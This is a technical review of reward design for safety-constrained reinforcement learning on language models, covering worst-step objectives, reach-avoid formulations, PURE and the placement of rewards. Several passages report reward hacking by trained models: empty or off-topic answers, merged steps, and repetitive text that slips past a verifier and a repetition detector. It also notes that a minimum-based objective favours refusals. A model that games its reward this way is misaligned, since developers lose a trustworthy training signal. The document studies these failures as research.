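One can read the second form as a task that stops after the current step with probability $1-\gamma$. Its contraction is tighter, so learning converges faster. When every score is 0 or −1, the two forms give the same value, which is $-\gamma^k$ for a violation $k$ steps ahead. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per token, a violation 500 tokens away has a value of −0.0066. A discounted minimum resists padding, but like a discounted sum, it gives little weight to distant violations.

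Scores above zero make discounting harder. A safe step's score of 0.5 shrinks towards zero the later the step comes, which lowers the minimum even though nothing has gone wrong. Akametalu and colleagues prevent this by subtracting the highest possible score before discounting and adding it back afterwards. But this can hide a distant violation. If scores run from −1 to 1, and every step scores 1 except for a single violation of −1 that comes 500 steps ahead, a discount of 0.0066 at that step gives a shifted value of $1 - 2 \times 0.0066 \approx 0.99$, which indicates safety.

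*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) discounts without the shift. A discount factor is positive, so it cannot change a score's sign. The late violation gives −0.0066, which is still negative and so still marks a violation. The paper proves that the matching update is a contraction, and its numerical tests agree closely with standard reachability solutions. For text the benefit is doubtful, because a learned critic will rarely be accurate enough to tell −0.0066 from zero.

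Because a language model samples its tokens at random, averaging scores before taking the minimum can give a different result from taking the minimum first, with or without a discount. Suppose the current sentence scores −0.3 and the next will score 0 or −1 with equal probability. The worst score will then be −0.3 or −1, which averages −0.65. If a critic predicts the average of the next score, −0.5, and the equation takes the minimum of that and −0.3, the result is −0.5, which understates the harm.

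The difficulty goes away if the score only records whether a violation has occurred. Ganai and colleagues define

$$\phi(s) = \max\Big\{ \mathbb{1}[\text{violation at } s],\ \min_\pi \mathbb{E}\,\phi(s') \Big\},$$

the probability that some violation occurs from here on under the best policy. If there is a violation now, the maximum is 1 whatever follows. Otherwise it equals the average over the next step, so the order no longer matters. Without the minimisation, the same recursion gives the probability for a given model. The model with a 1 in 10,000 chance per token has a value of about 0.095 at the start of a 1,000-token response, and the value falls as clean text accumulates. A critic trained on this quantity predicts something a developer can check against a count of bad responses. The price is that a mild violation and a grave one look the same.

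### Reaching a goal without a violation

A model can avoid harm by writing nothing, so the objective also needs the end-of-sequence reward for quality. This is usually added to the safety reward in a weighted sum. With a weight of 1 on each, an answer with quality 3 and a violation of −1 scores 2, which beats an answer with quality 1 and no violation. The same kind of trade-off arises in robotics, where a vehicle should reach a target and stay out of danger while minimising a cost such as fuel use. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) observes that substituting a weighted sum for this problem leads to policies that do not minimise the cost.

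Reachability theory offers objectives that require both parts. Let $\ell(s)$ be positive when the text so far solves the user's problem, and let $q(s)$ now be positive when a step is safe. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, set out the standard tasks side by side. In a *reach-avoid* task, the system must reach the goal and stay safe until then:

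$$\max_t \min\Big\{ \ell(s_t),\ \min_{k \le t} q(s_k) \Big\}.$$

In a *constrained terminal-set* task, it must be at the goal at the final moment and stay safe until then:

$$\min\Big\{ \ell(s_T),\ \min_{t} q(s_t) \Big\}.$$

Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, add a *reach-always-avoid* task, in which the system must touch the goal at some moment and stay safe before and after:

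$$\min\Big\{ \max_t \ell(s_t),\ \min_t q(s_t) \Big\}.$$

These differences matter for text generation. The table gives each objective's value for four versions of the support assistant's answer. A condition scores +1 if it holds and −1 if it fails.

| Answer | Reach-avoid | Reach-always-avoid | Constrained terminal-set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak in sentence 3, solution in sentence 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
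| Solution in sentence 3, leak in sentence 5 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Solution in sentence 3, spoilt in sentence 5, no leak | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Solution in sentence 5, no leak | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Reach-avoid ignores everything after the goal is reached, which suits a spacecraft that has docked but not an assistant that keeps writing. Reach-always-avoid penalizes a leak after that point, but not later text that spoils a correct solution. The constrained terminal-set task fits best when the finished response must work and no part of it may do harm. It is also easy to compute for a sampled response, by taking the minimum of the per-token safety scores and the final quality score. Its Bellman equation is the worst-step equation with $V(s_T) = \min\{q(s_T), \ell(s_T)\}$ at the EOS token.

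Taking the minimum of the scores requires no weights, but the scores must be on comparable scales. If quality runs from −10 to 10 and safety from −1 to 1, a poor answer's quality score of −4 is lower than the safety score for even the worst leak. Only the sign of the minimum is independent of scale. Improving a score that isn't the lowest also leaves the reward unchanged, so when a violation sets the minimum, better advice doesn't raise the reward.

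For reach-avoid, the Bellman equation is

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ q(s),\ \max\big\{ \ell(s),\ \max_a V(s') \big\} \Big\}.$$

The current step must be safe, and the goal must be reached either now or later. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, made this condition usable for learning by adding a discount $\gamma$, which again acts as a probability of continuing. They proved that the goal can be reached safely from any state with a positive discounted value. Some states where this is possible may not have a positive value, but the set of states that do grows to include them as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

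Hsu and colleagues also explain why reaching the goal and staying safe can't be solved as separate problems. In some states, a vehicle can reach the goal or stay safe, but not both. Text generation has the same problem. If the only way to answer a customer is to quote another customer's record, a quality critic correctly indicates that a good answer is available and a safety critic correctly indicates that a safe one is, but no answer is both good and safe.

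Sharpless and colleagues handle reach-always-avoid by redefining the goal. They first compute $V_A(s)$, the worst-step value from $s$ onward, and then solve a reach-avoid problem with $\min\{\ell(s), V_A(s)\}$ in place of $\ell(s)$. Reaching the goal therefore counts only if the system can stay safe afterwards.

The policy also needs information about what has already happened. In their example, a robot will cross a minor hazard to reach a target but not otherwise, and its current position alone doesn't show whether it has already reached the target. Adding the best goal score and the worst safety score so far to the state solves this, and they prove that no further history would help. In text generation, the prefix already contains this information.

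Sharpless and colleagues' algorithm, DOHJ-PPO, is a version of PPO with extra networks that learn the simpler problems alongside the combined one. Across simulated tasks with a hopping robot, an F-16, a running robot and a navigation environment, each over 1,000 trials, it came first or second in success rate against ten other methods. Most of the others often achieved one of the two objectives but seldom both. When random noise disturbed the running robot in the reach-always-avoid task, DOHJ-PPO led by 8 to 22 percentage points up to moderate noise, but at the highest level every method did equally badly. These noise results show the best of three runs, so they overstate how well every method typically performs. As the researchers acknowledge, the order of taking averages and minima matters here too, so they have no guarantee for environments that are themselves random. They did not test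 the algorithm on text.

### PURE: training on the worst step

Evidence from language models comes from mathematics. A *process reward model* scores each intermediate step of a solution, and developers often use one to pick the best of many solutions by comparing their lowest step scores. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, noticed that training nevertheless adds the step scores up. Their method, PURE, trains on the minimum as well. Let $w$ be the step with the lowest score in an $n$-step solution. The return from step $t$ is

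$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

PURE's return gives every step up to the worst one the worst step's score, since the earlier steps led the model there. Later steps get zero, whereas the worst-step value would still count a lesser fault after the worst one. In safety training, PURE's return would therefore not penalize a milder disclosure that came after a graver one.

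PURE obtains this return without new training code, by rescaling the step scores and then adding them as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i .$$

The fraction gives the largest weight to the lowest score, and the temperature $T$ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on that score. For response A with $T = 0.1$, the violation gets a weight above 0.999 and the total is almost −1. For response B, all five weights are 0.2, so each sentence contributes −0.06 and the total is −0.3. Adding the rescaled scores ranks responses nearly the same way as taking the minimum. Each rescaled score goes on the last token of its step, and a reward for the final answer, if there is one, goes on the last token of the response.

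Cheng and colleagues describe a nine-step solution from training. The model only planned in the first three steps, which the process reward model scored highly, and made errors while calculating the answer in the other six. Summing the scores gave the planning steps advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. It gave the calculation steps advantages between −0.17 and −1.24, even though the first of them was correct. A model trained on these advantages learns to plan and never calculate. Rescaling the scores with $T = 1$ gave every step an advantage between −0.05 and −0.32, with the lowest at the first error.

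The experiments used three Qwen2.5 models and about 8,000 competition-style problems. The baseline was a *verifiable reward* of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In the runs that combined this reward with process scores, only about 800 problems had known answers, and process scores supplied the rest of the signal. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed scores collapsed at step 25, with or without the verifiable reward. Average accuracy fell from 39.5% before training to around 30% by step 80. Runs that used the minimum score stayed stable for more than 200 steps. On one of the tests, runs with process scores needed about 30% as many steps as the verifiable reward alone to reach the same accuracy.

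| Average accuracy on five tests (%) | Before training | Process scores only | Verifiable reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Some of these figures are weaker than they look. Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3 for process scores alone, but the five scores they list average only 48.3, so on that model process scores alone did no better than the verifiable reward. The combination's jump to 53.3 comes almost entirely from AMC23, a 40-problem test where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, or nine more problems solved. All the results come from each run's best saved checkpoint. The combination won on all three models, but its margin is probably closer to the two or three points seen on the other two models than to five.

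The temperature comparison needs similar caution. On Qwen2.5-7B with both rewards, the average score was 45.6 at $T = 0.1$ and 42.8 at both 0.01 and 1.0, which suggests that a slightly softened minimum works better than a strict one. However, the five scores for $T = 0.1$ are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for process scores alone, so one of the two sets may be mislabeled.

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking, in which the process score rises while the solutions get worse:

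- **Planning without solving.** This is the effect of summed scores in the nine-step example. The model describes which identities to use and never puts in the numbers.
- **A single enormous step.** The software splits steps at blank lines. With a baseline computed per step, responses with more steps lost more, so the model stopped writing blank lines. A baseline computed per token removed the incentive.
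- **No steps at all.** The model answers "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or returns nothing. The process reward model scores each step without knowing that nothing follows, and it finds no error in these.

Taking the minimum delayed hacking but did not prevent it. With process scores alone, the empty answers appeared at about step 270 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and every such run ended in some form of hacking. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's inability to see ahead. The minimum itself probably contributes, because another step can lower it but never raise it, which favours short responses. A safety objective built on the minimum alone would push a model towards refusals for the same reason. Known answers for a tenth of the problems were enough to keep the combined run stable, since an empty answer fails the final check.

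The final check can fail too. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B that used both rewards and doubled the process scores, the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that still ended in a correct answer. The verifier gave them a full score, and training collapsed within five updates, at step 365. Giving such responses a reward of zero did not help much, because the model switched to near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed. The process reward model also missed these responses because its training data contained no such text.

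## What moving a reward changes in learning

PURE gives each rescaled step score as a reward at the last token of its step. A developer could instead add up the scores and give the total at the EOS token. Without discounting, each response's total reward would be the same. Whether the model learns equally well either way depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit, and most of the answer follows from the policy gradient.

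### Why earlier rewards drop out of the gradient

Training increases the expected total reward,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y P_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y), \qquad P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Since $\nabla P = P\, \nabla \log P$, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right].$$

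In this form, the total reward multiplies every token's gradient term, including rewards that arrived before the model wrote that token. The prefix $s_t$ contains everything that determined a reward $r_k$ from an earlier step, $k < t$, so $r_k$ doesn't depend on the choice of token $a_t$ and, like a baseline, adds nothing to the average update. Dropping these earlier rewards leaves each token's term multiplied by its reward-to-go $G_t$, which gives the usual form of the policy gradient.

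Suppose the text up to step $m$ determines a penalty, and the developer moves that penalty from the last token to token $m$. Each response's total reward stays the same, so $J$ and its gradient do too. Tokens up to and including $m$ have the penalty in their reward-to-go under both placements, but later tokens have it only if it arrives at the end. For those later tokens, the penalty adds a term to the update that averages to zero, because the prefix had already fixed the penalty, but is not zero in any single response. Moving the penalty to token $m$ removes this noise without changing the average update.

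This holds only without discounting, since a discount would make the earlier penalty larger. It also requires that the text up to the new position determine the score. If the developer applied the support assistant's leak penalty at sentence two, the reward-to-go of sentence three, which contains the leak, would no longer include the penalty, and training would stop discouraging that sentence. For the same reason, the quality score can't move earlier than sentence five if that sentence could still spoil the solution.

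### The leak in numbers

Assume that the support assistant leaks the phone number in sentence three with probability 0.1, whatever it wrote in the first two sentences, and that its quality score is always 1. The average total is then 0.9. In a response that does leak, the total is 0, and the five sentences receive these advantages:

| Scores and baseline | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
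| Both scores at the end, constant baseline of 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Penalty at sentence three, a baseline for each position | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact critic, either placement | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, every sentence has a reward-to-go of 0, and subtracting the baseline of 0.9 gives −0.9. The sentences that solve the customer's problem therefore get the same downward push as the sentence with the phone number. A separate baseline for each position would not help, because when both scores come at the end, the average reward-to-go is 0.9 at every position.

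When the penalty comes at sentence three, the average reward-to-go is 0.9 for the first three sentences and 1 for the last two. The leaking response has rewards-to-go of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, so its last two sentences match the average and get zero. The first two are still penalized for the leak, though they did nothing to cause it.

An exact critic also assigns them no blame. It predicts 0.9 before the leak in sentence three. If the penalty comes at the end, the critic predicts 0 after the leak, because the −1 is still to come. If the penalty comes at sentence three, the −1 arrives immediately and the critic predicts 1 for the rest. In both cases the leaking sentence leads to a total of 0, which is 0.9 below the earlier prediction, and no other sentence changes the prediction.

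The placement of a reward matters to the extent that the critic is missing or wrong. A perfect critic's value estimate, computed from the prefix, would already include any information that an earlier penalty could add. In practice, critics are far from perfect, and GRPO has none.

### How much noise the placement removes

The penalty on sentences four and five does no harm on average, because every continuation after a given leak gets the same −0.9, and pushing all of them down equally leaves their probabilities unchanged. But a language model seldom writes from the same long prefix twice in training, so an update usually lowers the probability of the one continuation that was sampled, and that error has to be canceled by updates from other samples.

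Spreading the blame over more sentences increases the variance of the update. In the example, a sentence that shares the blame gets an advantage of −0.9 in a tenth of responses and +0.1 in the rest, so its squared advantage averages 0.09. If each sentence contributes a gradient of similar size, the mean squared size of the whole update is proportional to 0.45 in the first row of the table, 0.27 in the second and 0.09 in the third. For a leak at token 100 of a 1,000-token response, the ratio would be 1,000 to 100 to 1. Moving the penalty to the leak would then remove about nine-tenths of the noise that the penalty causes, and the developer would need roughly a tenth as many responses to average it out. A varying quality score would add further noise under both placements.

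Only the plain policy gradient has exactly the same average under both reward placements. PPO clips its updates and GRPO divides by a standard deviation. These operations act on the noisy values, so moving the reward can also change the average update.

### An imperfect critic and the choice of λ

The exact-critic row assumes that the advantage estimate relies wholly on the critic, which means setting $\lambda = 0$ in generalised advantage estimation. Suppose instead that the critic has learned the average for each position but can't yet recognise a leak. The same response then receives:

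| $\lambda$ | Both scores at the end | Penalty at sentence three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, −0.9 | 0, 0, −0.9, 0, 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.73, −0.77, −0.81, −0.86, −0.9 | −0.81, −0.86, −0.9, 0, 0 |
| 1 | −0.9, −0.9, −0.9, −0.9, −0.9 | −0.9, −0.9, −0.9, 0, 0 |

When both scores come at the end, the critic's prediction error occurs at sentence five, where the total is lower than predicted. At $\lambda = 0$, the update penalizes only that sentence and not the leak, so the model never learns to avoid the leak, however many responses it writes. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), which introduced the method, warns that more samples can make up for variance, but bias like this can lead the algorithm to a solution that is not even a local optimum.

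Raising $\lambda$ spreads the surprise backwards over earlier tokens. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the leak gets most of its share of the penalty in a five-step response. In a longer response, a penalty that arrives 100 tokens after the leak reaches it with a weight of only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, until the critic learns to predict the leak's effect on the score. At $\lambda = 1$, the full penalty reaches the leak and every other token.

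The right-hand column is exactly what a perfect critic would give under either placement. So in this example, a very crude critic gives the same results as a perfect one when the penalty is applied as soon as it is incurred.

### Why a group baseline gives every token the same credit

If one response in a GRPO group of ten leaks, every token in that response gets an advantage of −3, and every token in the other nine responses gets about +0.33.

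The responses in a group share only the prompt. By the fourth sentence, each has a different prefix, so the group has no other sample for estimating the average reward of continuing from that prefix. The group mean estimates the value at the first token, but the algorithm uses it at every later token too.

Moving the penalty has no effect if the developer adds the step scores into a single total for each response. It helps only in the version of GRPO that credits each token with the step scores still to come. To get a baseline for each prefix as well, the model would have to write several continuations from every prefix, which soon takes a lot of compute.

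### Potential-based shaping

Moving a penalty is a special case of a general way to change rewards without changing the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, let $\Phi(s)$, the *potential*, be any function of the state, and add the change in potential to the reward at each step. Without discounting,

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

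with $\Phi = 0$ once the response has ended. Summed over a response, the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r'_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t + \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1) = R - \Phi(x).$$

Only the potential of the prompt remains, and the model does not influence the prompt. Every policy's expected total reward therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies, and therefore the optimal policy, stays the same.

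To move the leak's penalty, let $\Phi$ be −1 for any prefix that contains the phone number and 0 otherwise. At sentence three, the potential falls from 0 to −1, which adds a reward of −1. At the EOS token, it returns to 0, which adds +1 and cancels the original penalty there.

By the same cancellation, moving a reward doesn't change the advantages computed with an exact critic. The reward-to-go from prefix $s$ changes by $-\Phi(s)$ whatever the next token is, so $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ both fall by $\Phi(s)$ and the advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, stays the same.

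Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other addition to the reward may make a suboptimal policy look best unless one assumes more about the task. They traced some well-known "bugs" in earlier shaping schemes to such additions. The bonus of 0.1 for each clean sentence has this fault, because a model could collect it by padding. To turn the bonus into a potential, the developer would have to subtract the accumulated sum at the end, so that a model writing ten clean sentences would gain 1 along the way and lose 1 at EOS.

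For text, the condition only requires the added rewards to sum to the same total for every response to a given prompt. This is because a prefix records everything the model has written, so one can always define $\Phi$ as the sum of the added rewards so far. Responses that hit the length cap must also meet this requirement. If a developer corrects the total only at the EOS token, a model can keep its bonuses by never producing that token.

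Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* supports the view that reward placement can substitute for a critic. He proved that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout training as one without them whose initial Q-values include the potential. In this sense, an early penalty works like building the penalty into the critic's initial estimates. The proof covers algorithms that learn Q-values directly, so it applies to PPO only by analogy. PPO has a closer link to shaping, because its critic's temporal-difference error, $r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, is the reward after shaping with the critic's own prediction as the potential.

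### Learning step rewards from totals

If the total reward is the sum of step rewards, perhaps a developer who records only totals can recover the rest by regression. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied this for *offline* learning, where the data are a fixed set of $n$ responses from some earlier policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$. Their procedure chooses, from a class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals:

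$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \sum_{t} r(s_t^i, a_t^i) - R_i \Big)^2 .$$

Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the estimated value of any policy $\pi$ differs from its true value by at most a constant times

$$T^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C(\pi) = \max_{t,s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s_t,a_t)} .$$

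Here $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. The *coverage coefficient* $C(\pi)$ is large when the new policy often does things that the old one rarely did. Learning from step rewards depends on the same coefficient, and Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from total rewards is no harder, up to a polynomial factor in the number of steps. They suggest that any gap in practice comes from the algorithms.

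The theorem is surprising because regression on totals can miss large errors within a response. A reward function may overrate the first half of every response by 5 and underrate the second half by 5 without affecting the fit. Jia and colleagues rule out harmful cases with an argument about shared states. Suppose that two openings, A and B, lead to the same state, from which two endings, C and D, are possible. If the total error is close to zero for all four combinations, A and B must have nearly the same error, and C and D must both have nearly the opposite error. The errors therefore still cancel when a new policy combines the openings and endings in other proportions.

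The argument applies only when different openings can lead to the same state. This can happen in robotics, but not in text generation when the state is the whole prefix, because different openings always leave different prefixes. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss token-level training on preferences, where the coverage coefficient in effect becomes the ratio between a whole response's probabilities under two policies. That ratio can grow exponentially with response length. If a new policy makes each token of some 100-token response 1.1 times as likely as before, the ratio is $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000, and the bound requires about 14,000 times as many responses for the same accuracy.

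The polynomial factor can also be large. In a comparison with an existing offline algorithm, Jia and colleagues find a $T^3$ factor difference in the number of samples when the total reward isn't confined to a fixed range. That factor is 125 for five sentences and a billion for 1,000 tokens. However, the comparison is between two upper bounds, and nobody has shown that learning from totals requires that many more samples.

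Theorem 1 also assumes that the true step rewards belong to the class $\mathcal{R}$ and add up to the total. When states are whole prefixes, any score, even a worst-step score, can be written as a sum by assigning all of it to the last token. But the theorem then gives little information about where the reward belongs. The bound covers the average total that a policy earns, and a reward function that assigns the leak's −1 to sentence five predicts that total just as well as one that assigns it to sentence three.

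### Advantages work as step rewards, Q-values can fail

Another way to turn total rewards into step rewards is to have some policy $\mu$ finish the response several times from each step and average the results. These averages estimate $Q^\mu$, and subtracting the average taken before the step gives the advantage $A^\mu$. Jia and colleagues prove that, of the two, only the advantage can safely be added up as step rewards.

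For text, where the chosen token determines the next prefix,

$$A^\mu(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V^\mu(s_{t+1}) - V^\mu(s_t),$$

which is the original reward shaped with the potential $V^\mu$. Its sum over a response is $R - V^\mu(x)$, so the best policy is the same as before, whatever policy $\mu$ is. (Jia and colleagues prove the general case, in which the next state may be random, from a standard identity for the difference between two policies' values.) The Q-value is $r_t + V^\mu(s_{t+1})$, without the subtraction. Adding up Q-values counts the expected future again at every step and so favours responses that look promising early.

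Their counterexample has two steps. In the first, the support assistant chooses between diagnosing the fault and offering a standard workaround. A good follow-up to the diagnosis earns 1 and a bad one earns 0, while the workaround earns 2/3 or 1/2. The policy $\mu$ diagnoses the fault but always writes the bad follow-up, so the diagnosis looks worthless in its record.

| Opening, with a good follow-up | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
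|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Workaround | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A model trained on the Q-values learns to offer the workaround and loses a third of the attainable reward. Jia and colleagues call using Q-values as rewards theoretically incorrect, and note that it is common in language-model training. One constructed example doesn't show how often using Q-values this way goes wrong in practice. The guarantee for advantages requires the estimates to be accurate on the text that the trained model will eventually generate, and $\mu$ may seldom have produced similar text.

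### Limits when the model explores for itself

Reinforcement learning on a language model is usually *online*, meaning that the model writes new responses as it learns. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, asked when totals are enough in that setting. Their answer is favourable when the task has low *coverability*, which means that a single distribution of states and actions can cover, to within a modest factor, everything that any policy under consideration might do. Their algorithm then gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after a number of episodes proportional to

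$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, T^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the coverability and $d$ measures the complexity of the candidate functions. This is about $T$ times as many as a comparable method needs with step rewards.

The algorithm fits the reward function and the value function together, because fitting the reward first can leave the learner stuck on a worse action. In a two-step example, the true rewards are 0.20 for the first step and, at the second, 0.20 for action A or 0.19 for action B. A learner that sees only totals and has tried only B has observed 0.39. That total also fits a wrong reward function that gives 0 for the first step, 0.38 for A and 0.39 for B. If the learner adopts the wrong function, it prefers B and never tries A, whose total of 0.40 would have revealed the mistake. Seeing the 0.20 at the first step would have revealed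 it immediately. The problem is less severe for a language model, which samples its tokens and would sometimes try A, but this may take a long time if A has a very low probability.

Chen and colleagues then construct tasks in which learning from totals takes exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards. The agent looks for a hidden direction $v$ in $d$ dimensions by choosing a direction $a$. Apart from constants and an overall factor of 1/3, the reward for the first step is the match $\langle a, v \rangle$ plus a small bonus for finding $v$, and the reward for the second step is $-\langle a, v \rangle$. An agent that sees both rewards learns after every attempt how close it came, and needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The two matches cancel in the total, so every wrong direction earns exactly 2/3. An agent that sees only the total therefore has to try the candidates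 one by one, and their number grows exponentially with $d$.

The total in this example resembles an exact-match check, which scores every wrong answer 0 however close it came, though nobody would design a reward that way on purpose. The favourable result doesn't rule out such cases for text. If any policy is allowed, coverability equals the number of possible responses, because each response could be the one that some policy always writes. For ten tokens from a vocabulary of two, it is already 1,024. In practice, pretraining and the drift penalty keep the policy near sensible text, and a terminal reward probably works as well as it does because the model starts with a fair chance of success.

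### Per-token and terminal rewards on the same task

Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, used both kinds of reward to train small transformers to reverse a sequence of tokens. The paper introduces TPO, which, like GRPO, samples several candidates for each prompt and standardises their scores into $u_i$. TPO then trains the model to match a target distribution proportional to $p_i^{\text{old}} e^{u_i}$, where $p_i^{\text{old}}$ is the candidate's probability before the update. The updates stop once the model matches the target. Kaddour compared TPO with GRPO, with a version of PPO that has no critic, and with DG, which also has no critic and uses one sample per prompt.

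In the per-token experiments, the reward was the fraction of tokens that the model reversed correctly. TPO and GRPO sampled eight candidate next tokens at every prefix, giving each prefix its own baseline. In the terminal experiments, they sampled eight complete responses, and a response received a reward only if all its tokens were correct. The table shows results for a vocabulary of two.

| | Per-token reward, 10 tokens: steps until 1% of tokens are wrong | Terminal reward, 7 tokens: wrong sequences after 2,000 episodes | Terminal reward, 10 tokens: wrong sequences after 2,000 episodes |
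|---|---|---|---|
| TPO | 58 | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| GRPO | 904 | 14.5% | 50.4% |
| PPO | 872 | 12.0% | over 95% |
| DG | 199 | 33.8% | over 95% |

PPO and DG trained on fewer responses here because they draw only one per prompt. With equal numbers of responses, they still got over 95% of the ten-token sequences wrong, compared with 48.7% for GRPO and 19.0% for TPO.

All four methods could learn the ten-token task from per-token rewards, but three did badly with a terminal reward. The terminal reward also replaced partial credit with all-or-nothing credit, and the error measures differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward's position. If 7.4% of ten-token sequences are wrong, as few as 0.74% of the tokens may be wrong, so TPO may have lost little from the change.

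Two other results from the same paper help to separate the position of a reward from its content. In one, the reward still arrived per token, but the model got credit only up to its first mistake. On four variants of the ten-token task, GRPO had needed between 104 and 352 steps with ordinary per-token credit. With the stricter credit it reached 1% error on none of them within 1,000 episodes, and neither did PPO, while TPO and DG succeeded on all four. So a reward can arrive at every token and still teach too little. (The 352 steps are for reversal with a vocabulary of two, apparently the same task on which GRPO took 904 in the table, so these step counts vary a good deal between sets of runs.)

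In the other, Kaddour kept the terminal reward and changed GRPO's settings. On eight-token sequences with 32 responses per prompt, about 90% of groups contained no correct response at the start, which left GRPO no advantage to learn from in those groups. GRPO's final error was 37.6% with two passes of updates over each batch, 6.3% with four and 1.1% with sixteen. TPO's error stayed below 2.3% for every number of passes. In the seven-token runs, removing GRPO's drift penalty raised its error from 14.5% to 66.6%. A terminal reward was enough for this task with the right settings, but GRPO was very sensitive to them.

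Kaddour also trained two language models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters with terminal rewards. On grade-school mathematics, TPO and GRPO both finished at about 85–87%. On a graph-colouring puzzle with Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO stayed near zero for 300 steps while TPO reached about 0.96. Both runs used the same reward, which fits the suggestion by Jia and colleagues that poor results with terminal rewards may be due to the algorithm. Kaddour leaves open whether TPO's advantage persists at 7 billion parameters and above.

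### Sparse and dense rewards in language models

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, varied how much information the reward gave and how likely the model was to succeed before training. In their first task, the model had to produce a specific film quotation. The sparse reward was 1, with a penalty for length, if the response contained the quotation, and 0 otherwise. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.5% to only 10.0%. Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 attempts before training, and training did not change that.

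The dense reward was the edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the response into the quotation. It raised Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50%. As Clay and colleagues point out, the edit distance is a single score for the whole response, not a score for each token. The improvement therefore came entirely from partial credit and not from moving a reward. However, when the researchers first trained a model to produce the quotation and then applied reinforcement learning, the edit distance led to fewer exact matches than the sparse reward, probably because a near miss already received most of the score.

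Their second task was one problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The sparse reward was based on the final answer. For the dense reward, a language model judged the reasoning and gave rising credit for up to five intermediate results. The researchers made two variants of the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one trained on the correct solution and one trained to avoid it.

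| Correct answers in 128 attempts | Before reinforcement learning | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained to avoid the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The jump from 10.2% to 92.2% is strong evidence that dense credit can teach a model something it could hardly do before, which some researchers had doubted. But the conditions were ideal, because Clay and colleagues trained on a single problem and knew its solution when they wrote the five intermediate goals. Few developers can do that for thousands of prompts. Where the model already succeeded a quarter of the time, the dense reward added less than one percentage point, or one attempt out of 128.

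The variant trained to avoid the solution never gave the correct answer under either reward. Under the dense reward, its average score still rose steadily to about 0.6 because it earned credit for intermediate results. A developer who watched only that score would have thought the training was going well.

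## Obtaining a safety score before the response ends

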